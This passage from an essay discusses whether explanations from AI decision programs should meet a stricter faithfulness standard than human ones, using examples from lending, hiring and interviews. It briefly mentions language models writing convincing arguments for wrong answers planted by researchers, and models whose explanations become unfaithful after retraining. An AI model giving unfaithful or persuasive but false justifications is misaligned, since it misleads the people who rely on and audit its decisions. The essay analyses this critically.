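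Fairness is the hardest of these aims to meet in this way. Suppose a bank's program rejects black applicants with credit scores below 720 but rejects similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so the bank can give a plausible justification for each rejection. Defenders of the proposal reply that the bank should regularly compare its justifications, which would expose the inconsistency.

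That would work for credit scores, because the justifications contain numbers that auditors can compare. It would work less well for an employer whose program labels one candidate overqualified and another vague. To find out whether the program treated them alike, auditors might have to change the candidates' names and see whether the decisions changed. They would then be investigating what caused the decisions, which the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

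The proposal also depends on people noticing bad arguments. Its defenders expect an argument for a wrong decision to contain a mistake of fact or logic that an expert could spot. But language models have written convincing arguments for wrong answers planted by researchers, and a busy doctor or loan officer may not look closely.

### Definition, pass mark and remedy

People who disagree about a "stricter standard" may be asking different questions: whether a faithful explanation is the same thing for a machine as for a person, how faithful an explanation has to be before we rely on it, or what to do when it isn't faithful enough.

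The same definition of faithful explanation can apply to people and machines. If a loan officer and a program both turn down an applicant because of her postcode, "your income was too low" is unfaithful whichever of them gives it. The appropriate level of detail depends on the question, not on whether a person or a machine is answering. None of the arguments for treating machines differently requires a different definition of faithfulness.

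The standard can differ from one decision to another. Zerilli and colleagues would make it stricter when the stakes are higher, Hill when the decision-maker's hidden processes are unpredictable, and Barez and colleagues when there is little other evidence to check. These considerations will often favour a stricter standard for machines. For example, a new program that screens every applicant for a national employer should meet a stricter standard than a manager who hires one assistant. But a judge who alone decides whether someone goes to prison should meet a stricter standard than a program that sorts holiday photographs.

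The remedy has to depend on what is possible and permissible. If an interviewer's explanations leave out the effect of accents on her decisions, her employer can have candidates answer in writing, add a second interviewer or give every candidate the same questions, but it can't inspect her brain or erase what she has learned. If a program has the same fault, its developer may be able to trace the cause, retrain the program or withdraw every copy. The developer may also have to repeat the tests on each new version, because a model that explained its decisions faithfully before retraining may not do so afterwards.
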